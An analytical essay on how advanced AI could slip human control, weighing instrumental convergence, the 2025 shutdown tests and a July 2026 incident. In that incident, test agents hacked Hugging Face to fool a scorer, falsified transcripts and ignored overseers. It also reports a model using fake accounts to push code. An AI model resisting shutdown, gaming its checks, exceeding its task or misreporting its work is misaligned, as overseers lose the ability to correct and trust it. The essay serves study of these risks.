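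Without such experiments, people can agree on what a model did and still disagree about whether to trust it. AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in their studies of the July incident, and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

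## Why the combination matters more than any one property

People already live with things that have one or two of the four properties. A chess engine plans toward a goal, Knight Capital's trading software placed orders that nobody had approved, and a chatbot without tools can discuss almost any subject. None of these systems resisted the people in charge. Resistance requires several of the properties at once, and a small calculation shows why.

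### A planner with an off switch

Suppose a machine earns 1 point for every step of work it completes. After each step there is a 10% chance that its operators switch it off, and from then on it earns nothing. Before it starts, it can disable the switch at a cost of 2 points. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score over n steps is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

If it disables the switch, it scores n − 2 points over n steps. Over two steps, leaving the switch alone is worth 1.9 points and disabling it is worth 0. Over 100 steps, leaving it alone is worth about 10 points and disabling it is worth 98. Disabling the switch is the better choice when the work lasts at least eight steps.

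Whether the machine earns its points for tax returns or poems, it earns none while it is off. That gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, even though it doesn't fear anything or dislike its operators. Stuart Russell's version of this argument is "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes.

However, the calculation assumes that the machine has several properties together. It has a goal, since it prefers a higher score to a lower one. It has agency, since it works out the effects of a choice 100 steps ahead and acts without asking anyone. It has a small degree of strategic awareness, since its model of the world includes the operators and their switch. The example also treats disabling the switch as a single action with a fixed penalty. Real operators might notice and cut the power some other way, and a machine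 would need some generality to cope with that. If it lacked any one of these properties, the machine would probably not get its 98 points.

A chess engine that earned 1 point per game under the same risk would also have an expected total of about 10 points over 100 games, but it could not reduce the risk, because it can only make chess moves and none of them disables the switch.

### Three accounts of the combination

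Researchers agree that the danger comes from a combination, but they disagree about what belongs in it. Carlsmith requires planning, strategic awareness and what he calls advanced capabilities, meaning that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give power to whoever does them very well, such as hacking or political strategy. He treats goals as part of planning. Generality is not on his list, so a system could qualify even if it excelled at only a few such tasks and did everything else badly.

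Bengio and colleagues argue that most kinds of loss of control require a system to have intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to it), so removing any one of these would prevent them. They expect situational awareness to arise when a system has all three, so they do not treat it as a separate ingredient. To develop this awareness, the system needs some way to observe its surroundings, a lasting record of its goal, and enough memory and reasoning to connect the two.

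In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) looks for high autonomy, generality and intelligence together, and in March 2025 described this combination as "currently unique to humans". That is much less clear now that the best AI agents can finish some tasks that take a person a week and learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people.

Disobedience is only one of the dangers Aguirre has in mind, so the list leaves out goals. A perfectly obedient system of this kind could still help a few companies absorb much of the economy, or let a criminal gang blackmail thousands of people at once. Aguirre is also concerned with predictability. Nobody can predict a good chess program's moves, but everyone can predict that it will only play chess. It is hard to foresee even what kinds of things a general system will do.

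The accounts disagree about some systems. Carlsmith would include a specialist hacking system that plans well and understands who could shut it down but can do little else. Aguirre would call it narrow, and Bengio's group would judge it largely by what it had access to. An obedient generalist falls within Aguirre's danger zone, while Carlsmith would expect it to seek power only if something was wrong with its objectives.

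Carlsmith's account fits active loss of control best, because generality matters in that case mainly as a source of abilities that bring power. But it leaves out affordances, which are easier for an operator to check and change than anything else on the lists. Aguirre's account is a better guide to passive loss, because people will hand over decisions most readily to a system that has always done as they asked.

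### Eight cases compared

The table applies the four properties to cases that often come up in this debate. Several of the entries are open to dispute.

| Case | Generality | Goals | Agency | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat | Narrow sonar, broader animal | Yes | Some | None known |
| Chimpanzee | Moderate | Yes | Can prepare hours ahead | None known |
| Calculator | None | None | None | None |
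| Chess engine | One game | Winning | Only inside the game | None |
| Self-driving car | Driving | A safe arrival | Chooses the manoeuvres, not the trip | Probably none |
| Virus | Narrow | Disputed | None | None |
| Corporation | Very broad | Disputed | High | High |
| Frontier AI agent | Broad on a computer | Assigned tasks, sometimes others | High on tasks a program can check | Partial |

The bat is a less clear example of narrowness than it seems, because although its sonar does one job, the animal also has to find a roost, raise young and avoid owls. Bostrom's comparison was about the sonar, which is the ability people can't match.

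Whether a virus has goals depends on whether we mean one particle or the whole population. Chemistry explains whether a single particle infects a cell. A population can seem cleverer because it produces many variants at random, and although a vaccine stops most of them, those that escape it multiply. This happens without any part of the virus predicting anything.

A self-driving car has a goal and acts without step-by-step direction. Bengio and colleagues count it as a narrow agent. The car's mistakes in traffic can kill people, but it is unlikely to take control of anything beyond the road.

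Corporations are the hardest to classify. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk means existential risk), remarks that people only vaguely understand corporations' goals and don't assume that those goals are coherent. One could also say that only the employees, not the company itself, have strategic awareness. This distinction hardly matters for predicting behaviour, since a tobacco company will lobby against a ban whichever way we describe it. Carlsmith avoids the question by counting corporations as human agents, because people are their main component.

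The last entry for the frontier agent is the most doubtful, because leading models have extensive knowledge of their situation but Mythos 5 often failed to use that knowledge when it mattered.

Only the corporation has a combination of properties like the AI agent's. A company such as Walmart is therefore a better precedent for living safely with advanced AI than an animal such as a bat.

### Whether power serves most goals

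The machine that disables its switch illustrates instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give a planner reason to seek the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom later developed the best-known version. His list of such means includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming better at thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) suggests that many or all of these are forms of power.

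In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical result along these lines. They defined the power of being in a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V(s) is the total reward an agent can collect from s onward if it acts as well as possible. E is the average over all the rewards the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) explains others' result that if one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much power as the second under most ways of assigning the rewards.

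For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms and stay forever in whichever room it picks. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four final outcomes, and being off gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. An agent that looks far enough ahead will therefore avoid switching itself off in the other 18.

Thorstad answers by replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three rooms, the best outcome lies in Dreamland three-quarters of the time. By the same reasoning, most agents will now enter Dreamland voluntarily. If defenders accept this, then simply adding Dreamland removes the danger. They could reply that any sensible agent would see nine ways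 of counting sheep as much the same. That is more plausible, but then we can infer little from the number of states about how an agent would treat the off switch either.

Gallow reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and picks her desires at random from all possible desires, including desires about her own actions. In a single choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. So if we know nothing about what the machine with the switch values, we should give even odds on whether it disables the switch. The calculation favoured disabling it because of the example's assumption that the machine earns points only while it is running.

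Gallow finds that agents with random desires lean toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping their present desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later. The third tendency can lead an agent to risk its life, so it is not the same as a desire to survive. Suppose such an agent, Sia, can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. If the game lasts up to ten rounds, she has eleven possible plans, and only one of them takes the safe option immediately. If she is equally likely to adopt any plan, the probability that she pulls the trigger at least once is 10 in 11.

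Other philosophers have objected to parts of the thesis. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal has not failed to pursue any goal it still has.

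Tarsney defends part of the thesis. Power helps with a wide range of goals, but often we cannot say which of two options gives more of it. A fishing fleet and a chemistry laboratory each allow things that the other does not, so we cannot predict which an agent would choose without knowing its goals. Tarsney finds that the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with that much power could do almost anything that its other options would have allowed, so almost any goal would favour taking it. Unfortunately, the thesis may therefore be of little use for predicting an agent's ordinary choices, and most useful for predicting the ones where a mistake would be hardest to reverse.

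Developers train AI systems to finish tasks rather than picking their goals at random, and most tasks are easier to finish while running than while switched off. This argument doesn't depend on counting possible goals, which the critics have shown is a bad way to predict what a system will do. Gallow accepts that training for a task makes a desire to perform it more likely, but sets the point aside to test Bostrom's argument. The critics' objections also have less force against Carlsmith's version of the thesis, which concerns systems that already plan, understand their situation and pursue some objective their designers didn't intend. He presents it as an empirical claim with possible exceptions, and imagines an electrical grid system that wrongly favours one town but never considers seizing more control to do so.

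### How much power, and at what price

Even a system that would benefit from power may not pursue it. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A catastrophe would require an AI system to value power so much, or people so little, that it would accept humanity's permanent loss of control in order to gain power.

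The machine with the switch gains about 88 points over 100 steps by disabling the switch. If it also valued staying under its operators' control at more than 88 points, it would leave the switch alone. Developers try to instil something like that value, and the question is whether it would still outweigh a much larger gain.

Thorstad thinks that worries about badly specified goals assume a machine that takes instructions very literally. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that gives every living person tumours because this is the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were superintelligent and its only goal were to find a cure. Its answer was no, on the grounds that the aim was to save lives. This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by such a request, but weaker evidence of what they will do, since Mythos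 5 did not always act on its own answers about harm to real people.

Grace argues that taking over the universe would help a little with finding romance, but it takes so much effort and so many resources that nobody looking for a partner considers it. Short-term goals give even less reason to gather resources. A player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game should not spend that time trying to get better at chess.

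We can add this cost to the example by supposing that the attempt to disable the switch might fail. If it succeeds with probability p, and the operators switch the machine off at once when it fails, the attempt is worth

98p − 2(1 − p) = 100p − 2.

Leaving the switch alone is worth about 10, so the attempt is worth making only if p, the chance of success, is above 12%. A machine with a 5% chance would leave the switch alone, but it would make the attempt if its chance rose to 20%, even though its goal was the same. Carlsmith makes this point about people. It makes little sense for most of us to spend a lifetime trying to found a billion-dollar company, but nearly everyone would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque.

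So Grace is probably right that seizing power is a bad strategy for today's AI agents, but this is little comfort about more capable ones. Grace's other reply is more promising. A machine that compares every option by a single score is an idealisation, and real systems may be what Grace calls pseudo-agents, which push toward an outcome in familiar ways without taking every opportunity to bring it about. A pseudo-agent might work hard to make Walmart profitable, and forecast its sales very well, without looking for strange and drastic ways to raise profits. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer such systems, since they cause fewer nasty surprises.

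Developers could encourage this by penalising attempts to gain power during training. Carlsmith thinks that might work, though he calls it "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep passing over plans it could see would succeed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that penalising only the attempts people notice could teach a model to hide its attempts, since gaining power often leads to results that earn a reward.

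### The shutdown tests of 2025

In 2025 Palisade Research, the group behind the chess experiments, tested for this kind of behaviour directly. It gave language models a series of simple problems to solve on a computer and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models, notably OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled the shutdown program and kept working, while others let the shutdown happen.

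Researchers at Google DeepMind suggested a less alarming explanation, which was that the models had been told to finish the problems but not clearly told that the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated that priority explicitly, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade also found that clearer instructions generally helped, although some models still resisted shutdown at times.

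Both explanations are consistent with the reasoning that a model cannot finish its work if it is switched off, but they suggest different responses. A model might disable a shutdown program just to finish its remaining problems, without caring about its own existence. If ambiguous instructions were the whole cause, operators can prevent the behaviour by stating their priorities, as they would for a new employee. However, this helps only with the conflicts they foresee, and an agent that works alone for a week will run into others. The cases in which a model resisted despite clear instructions are more worrying, but they come from artificial tests of models that are now old. Repeating the tests on newer models would provide limited evidence, because these models more often recognise when they are being tested.

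### Pathogens and computer worms

Some of the worst harms come from things with none of the four properties, or almost none. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, so a catastrophe doesn't require the combination. The combination matters for a narrower risk, which is losing control to something that works against people's attempts to regain it. The eradication of smallpox supports this account. The virus could not deliberately hide from vaccination teams or plan around them, and after they spent years finding each outbreak and immunising the people around it, the world was free of smallpox by 1980.

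Computer worms are a closer comparison because they spread through the same machines that AI agents use. In May 2017, a worm called WannaCry locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and registered it. The worm was programmed to stop if it got a response from that address, so most new infections stopped within hours. People had to write the altered versions that soon appeared, whereas an AI agent with the same access might have been able to write its own.

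Selection or design has made pathogens and computer viruses good at spreading, but Carlsmith notes that they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. Evolution partly makes up for this in pathogens. Influenza has no foresight, but it changes quickly enough that people regularly need new vaccines.

Bengio and colleagues add the example of invasive species, which can displace native ones just by using the same resources more efficiently. They think AI is more like an invasive species than a predator because companies design it to do people's work. If AI displaced people this way, the loss of control would be passive, and it could happen even if no AI system had strategic awareness. The combination of properties explains why some AI systems might resist correction, but a system that lacks one of them can still be dangerous.

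### Living with corporations

Corporations are a more serious challenge to the account, because they have all four properties and people have not lost control to them. Grace applies the usual argument for catastrophe from AI to corporations. They pursue goals, those goals differ from what is good for humanity, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right goals, and they can do far more than any individual. The argument then implies that corporations will take control of the future from humans. They do cause real problems, but few people expect that. Grace argues that anyone who still accepts the argument for AI has to explain how AI differs from corporations.

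One difference between corporations and advanced AI is that people run corporations. Carlsmith observes that human abilities limit a company and human values guide it, in ways that would not apply to a company without people. To do something monstrous, a firm needs engineers, accountants and drivers to go along with it, and any of them can refuse, resign or call a journalist. Staff also slow a company down, because a thousand employees can do more work than one but have to spend time coordinating.

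Corporations also face opponents of similar ability, such as governments, rival firms and unions. Bengio and colleagues argue that agreements between people tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. When a corporation is much stronger than the people it governs, they can lose control of their future, as Indians did under the East India Company. In the early nineteenth century, the company collected taxes across much of India and had an army of more than 200,000 soldiers. The British government took over its territories in 1858 but did not give control back to the Indians.

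In some respects, today's AI agents are weaker than any corporation. As Grace points out, they don't own property or vote, and their owners keep what the agents earn. People may also not trust them with important jobs, because nobody can verify their values. These are good reasons to expect AI systems to gain power slowly, if they gain it at all.

However, the two cases are becoming harder to distinguish because companies are giving more of their work to AI agents. A firm that replaced most of its staff with agents would keep its property, contracts and right to sue, but it would have far fewer employees who could refuse an order.

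## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in as a test of the tool model

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Nobody had ordered them to, and almost none of them refused to take part. This is a problem for the tool model of AI, the view that people choose the goals and AI systems only do what people use them for. Defenders of that view can reply, with a good deal of evidence, that people created the conditions that led to the break-in.

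### What happened

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to obtain a piece of secret text, the flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure how capable the models were. Some tasks were probably impossible, though nobody had intended that. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

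Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an agent that decided on 8 July that its task was impossible and left a request for help on an internal service that other agents used. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

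Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that a scoring program would read the record of their work and reject any improperly obtained flag. They therefore put most of their effort into fooling the scorer. On 11 July, hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their flags.

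The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private collections of code. Early on 12 July, most of the leading agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the others the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking anyone. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended.

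### The four properties in the record

The agents showed some generality, because they needed more than hacking skills. They divided up the work, set up mailboxes for private messages, and agreed on who could change shared files. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Nobody had given them these rules. But this all happened on computers, in a hacking test, so it is weak evidence of how they would do elsewhere. Their judgement was also uneven. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Security researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* considered the techniques old and were more impressed by the agents' endurance over some 17,600 actions in four and a half days.

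The evidence about goals comes mostly from the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classed 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the sorting in detail, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were cheating by looking for the answers. But an agent that only wants an answer can stop once it has one, and many of these agents already had their flags and carried on because they wanted the scorer to accept the flags, which looks a lot like reward-seeking.

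Sixty-six of the 100 also sought shared infrastructure or login details, which would be useful for almost any task. This is a modest case of instrumental convergence, since no agent needed to value such access for its own sake.

Wanting to pass does not explain why some agents ended their own runs, or risked ending them, to get information for the others. One had a large computing budget left but reasoned that its own prospects were already close to zero, so "Sacrifice rational." Like many of the agents that volunteered, it had seen a flag it was not supposed to have and expected the scorer to fail it anyway. The agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, and one researcher suggested this as an explanation, but Wijk and colleagues could not investigate it because training was outside the agreed scope.

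The clearest evidence is for agency. For several days, the agents made and revised plans without a person directing them. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it. It had taken over from the agent that started the message board. That agent had the same task but much less computing left, and it passed on its notes. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

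Much of this persistence came from OpenAI, which trained the research model to persist and gave some agents far more computing than its products allow. Agents with more time to reason were more likely to end up on the message board. OpenAI had also rewarded some of the behaviour by accident. During training, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website didn't let it set the time. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and earned its reward. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs used to make the research model.

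The agents reasoned at length about the scorer and often about automated security checks, but they rarely seemed to consider the people who could stop them. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait. A security executive told reporters that the attack was noisy because the agent had no reason to be quiet and "Nobody asked it to be." Many of the agents did understand that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that it was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

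Wijk and colleagues can't be sure that the agents never planned to deceive people. The transcripts were so long that they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They caught it adopting the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would be harder to find.

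Some agents had scruples, but these seldom made much difference. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to some data because it considered this social engineering, although it had probably taken part in the hacking itself. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did. Human employees may also keep quiet about a crime they discover at work, but when hundreds of them know about it, somebody usually tells.

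### Civilisations, rogue agents and company decisions

At the end of August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a widely read account of three successive AI "civilizations" at OpenAI. *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026) describes the argument that followed. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called Patel's account "dangerously misleading", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed. As quoted in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026), Seth accepted that the agents had done bad things that nobody expected and that testing and containment needed to improve, but he objected to Patel's language.

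Seth and Marcus have a good case about words for feelings, because a model that has learned from human writing can produce them whether or not it feels anything. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board, and Wijk and colleagues describe such agents as expressing great excitement.

"Civilization" also exaggerates how much the groups of agents had in common. OpenAI erased the earlier message board on 6 July, so the agents that started a new one two days later could not have read the old messages. A likelier link is that OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using such boards. But Patel's picture of one group using what another left behind has some basis. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found earlier agents' material and used it to get into OpenAI's own systems.

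Even without talk of civilisations and excitement, we still need to talk about aims to explain what the agents did. The aim of getting the scorer to accept a flag explains why agents that had their flags kept working, and why hundreds of them switched to Hugging Face once it looked useful. It also fits the behaviour of the leading coordinator, which seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face after finding no connection to its task. A group can also have abilities that its members lack without having a mind. In *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, Ananthaswamy (2026) recalls Marvin Minsky's theory that minds are made of parts too simple to think, and asks whether groups of AI agents might develop abilities that nobody foresaw.

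Two articles in Tech Policy Press make a different complaint, which is that talk of rogue agents draws attention away from OpenAI's decisions. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list the warnings over 64 days. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet on 26 May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the agents and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service. OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared. (The article attaches the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the June alert, but those figures are for July.)

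*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) compares the restart with the decisions that led to the Challenger disaster, where each problem that people judged manageable made the next one easier to accept. Singh adds that different teams saw different parts of the problem. The people leading the response in July did not know about the message board that others had noticed in June. OpenAI now runs a system that monitors models' written reasoning. The company's later checks suggest that this system would have raised the alarm over a day before the break-in, but it was not switched on for these tests.

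Most of this is compatible with METR's explanation. If a farmer leaves a gate open and a dog gets out and chases sheep, the farmer is responsible, even though the dog was after the sheep. OpenAI gave the agents what Singh calls "delegated discretion". It let them choose how to pursue their tasks, so it remained responsible for limiting what they could do, even if it did not foresee what they would choose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations to examine how training and working conditions produced an agent's motives, which would mean examining the company's decisions too.

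Nguyen and colleagues contradict METR by saying that a model's outputs reflect no independent intent, knowledge or agency, only human processes and decisions. Human decisions did produce the agents, but the agents could still have had aims. A company's hiring and training decisions also shape what its staff do, and investigators still ask what the staff were trying to achieve. Treating the agents as having aims doesn't excuse OpenAI. If the company knew that its model would keep looking for a way through, it had more reason to contain it.

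Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further and says that the agents coordinated as instructed. The record does not support this, since OpenAI meant them to be isolated and their instructions ruled out any method except exploiting the assigned flaw. Higgins is right, however, that the agreed scope of METR's inquiry excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's response. The inquiry therefore could not assess the company, although it provides the best public evidence about the agents.

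The company's choices made a large difference. In later experiments, OpenAI gave models the same software and standing instructions as its customers' versions, and their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. This is good news for customers, but it also means that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on a few paragraphs of instructions, which an operator could leave out.

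### A machine accident or an escaped animal

The break-in resembles Knight Capital's trading disaster in some ways. Staff had warnings but did not act on them in time, and people could later reconstruct the events and change the system. But unlike Knight's software, which left an accurate record of its mistakes, these agents worked hard to falsify theirs. The damage was therefore partly adversarial, even if the opponent the agents had in mind was a scoring program.

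The Next Web instead compares the agents to a bear, an analogy it borrows from TechCrunch. A bear at a campsite tries every cooler until one opens, and it makes a lot of noise because it isn't thinking about the rangers. This fits the agents' persistence and apparent lack of malice. But a bear that opens a cooler can't teach hundreds of others to do it the same day. Even the trained chimpanzees in the Zambian sanctuary passed on their skill slowly. On 11 July, one agent's discovery spread so quickly that the share of agents on the board who were taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

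The break-in therefore differed from both a machine accident and an animal escape, and it needed a different remedy. Engineers repair a faulty machine and restart it, and zookeepers mend the fence after an escape. OpenAI did much the same on 5 and 6 July, when it closed the route the agents had used and erased their messages. But the new agents had the same kind of impossible tasks and the same training to keep trying, and they found another way out within two days.

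## Whether advanced AI can remain a tool

Two claims support the idea that AI will stay a tool. One is a prediction that people will keep control of AI because of how they adopt and supervise technology. The other is a proposal to build tool AI, which answers or assists on request while people choose the goals and take the actions. Bengio and Aguirre reject the prediction but favour versions of the proposal.

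### AI as normal technology

The best-known case that advanced AI will remain a tool is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change society a great deal. But they argue that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

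Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they compare AI with people who use it, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. Chess is an exception, because a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the engine. They attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people run the rest.

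Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps by which people could lose control of AI. First, AI systems become more capable and so gain power. Then they use that power against human interests. Many safety researchers concentrate on the second step by trying to give powerful systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

They prefer methods from engineering and computer security to having a person approve every action, since the reviewer would soon start approving actions without checking them. Under "least privilege", for example, a system gets access only to what its task requires. A circuit breaker stops a system that crosses a set threshold, and reversible actions let people undo mistakes. An agent that pays invoices could have a daily limit and a delay before money leaves the bank, with no access to the settings for either.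 These measures would work even if nobody knew what goal the agent was pursuing.

Slow adoption should give people time to put such controls in place. Narayanan (2026) recounts in *What will be left for us to work on?* that factory owners first tried to replace their steam engines with electric power without changing anything else. It took 40 years to work out how to reorganise factories around electricity. AI products reach users much faster, but people may not use the features available to them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models for almost a year before the release of GPT-5, yet fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

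The original essay also expects organisations to test AI on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will withdraw it long before it runs a factory. Such testing is a good safeguard against machines that take instructions too literally, but a weaker one against a system that recognises tests and could behave differently during them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that people looking for it can examine the system's internals and use AI to help.

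### Objections to the prediction

In May 2026, oliviahelens objected in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that slow adoption reflects the institutions adopting a technology and reveals little about the technology itself. A change that takes decades could still be unlike any before it.

The essay also objects to comparing AI with people who use AI. If every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in its users, AI can never overtake them. Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer, but by about 2013 the human added nothing. Speed doesn't explain every case in which AI outperforms people. Researchers predicting the shapes of proteins had no time limit, yet accuracy had stalled at around 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The mathematical proofs of 2026 strengthen this objection, since mathematicians had worked on some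 of those problems for generations.

A calculation shows how a supervisor can become a burden. Suppose an AI system is right 95% of the time and its supervisor 80% of the time. The supervisor overrules it in one case in ten but can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Together they are right in

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 93.5%

of cases, which is worse than the AI system alone. An employer who looks only at accuracy will tell the supervisor to stop interfering. The supervisor might still be worth keeping to prevent rare disasters, but the benefit would be hard to see in ordinary results.

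Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. oliviahelens replies that language models have already passed the median public forecaster and, on one projection, will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. The results so far don't refute the first prediction, but the projected result would cast serious doubt on it.

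On persuasion, the rebuttal cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 usually beat people in one-to-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent. But people give up nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticized an earlier study for the same reason. Its costlier tests asked people to donate a £20 bonus to charity.

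Even if it is hard to talk people into knowingly harming themselves, this may not protect them very much, because they can still be tricked into it. Mythos 5 used fake identities when it tried to get malicious code approved. A maintainer who believed the identities were real would have seen an ordinary request and had no reason to think that approving it was against anyone's interest.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

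In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is normal. He agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan that its effects on jobs had so far been slow, but he was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological attacks. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their argument about jobs was never meant to cover misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The same is true of an agent that misbehaves on its own. OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face whether or not Hugging Face used them.

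The break-in was harder to reconcile with the 2025 guide, which said that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, and that controlling AI without giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The agents attacked during an internal test, not while customers were using them.

Two months later, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accepted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to development and testing. They also said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They still think extra money would do more good spent on control than on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend). They argue that known methods would have stopped the break-in,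 but that control will keep pace with better agents only if companies invest in it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. That is a fair description of what happened in July. However, people are most likely to find the clumsy attempts, so we can infer little from them about how many skilful ones there have been. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to link it to its own agents, and AISI has since found that agents are becoming harder to monitor.

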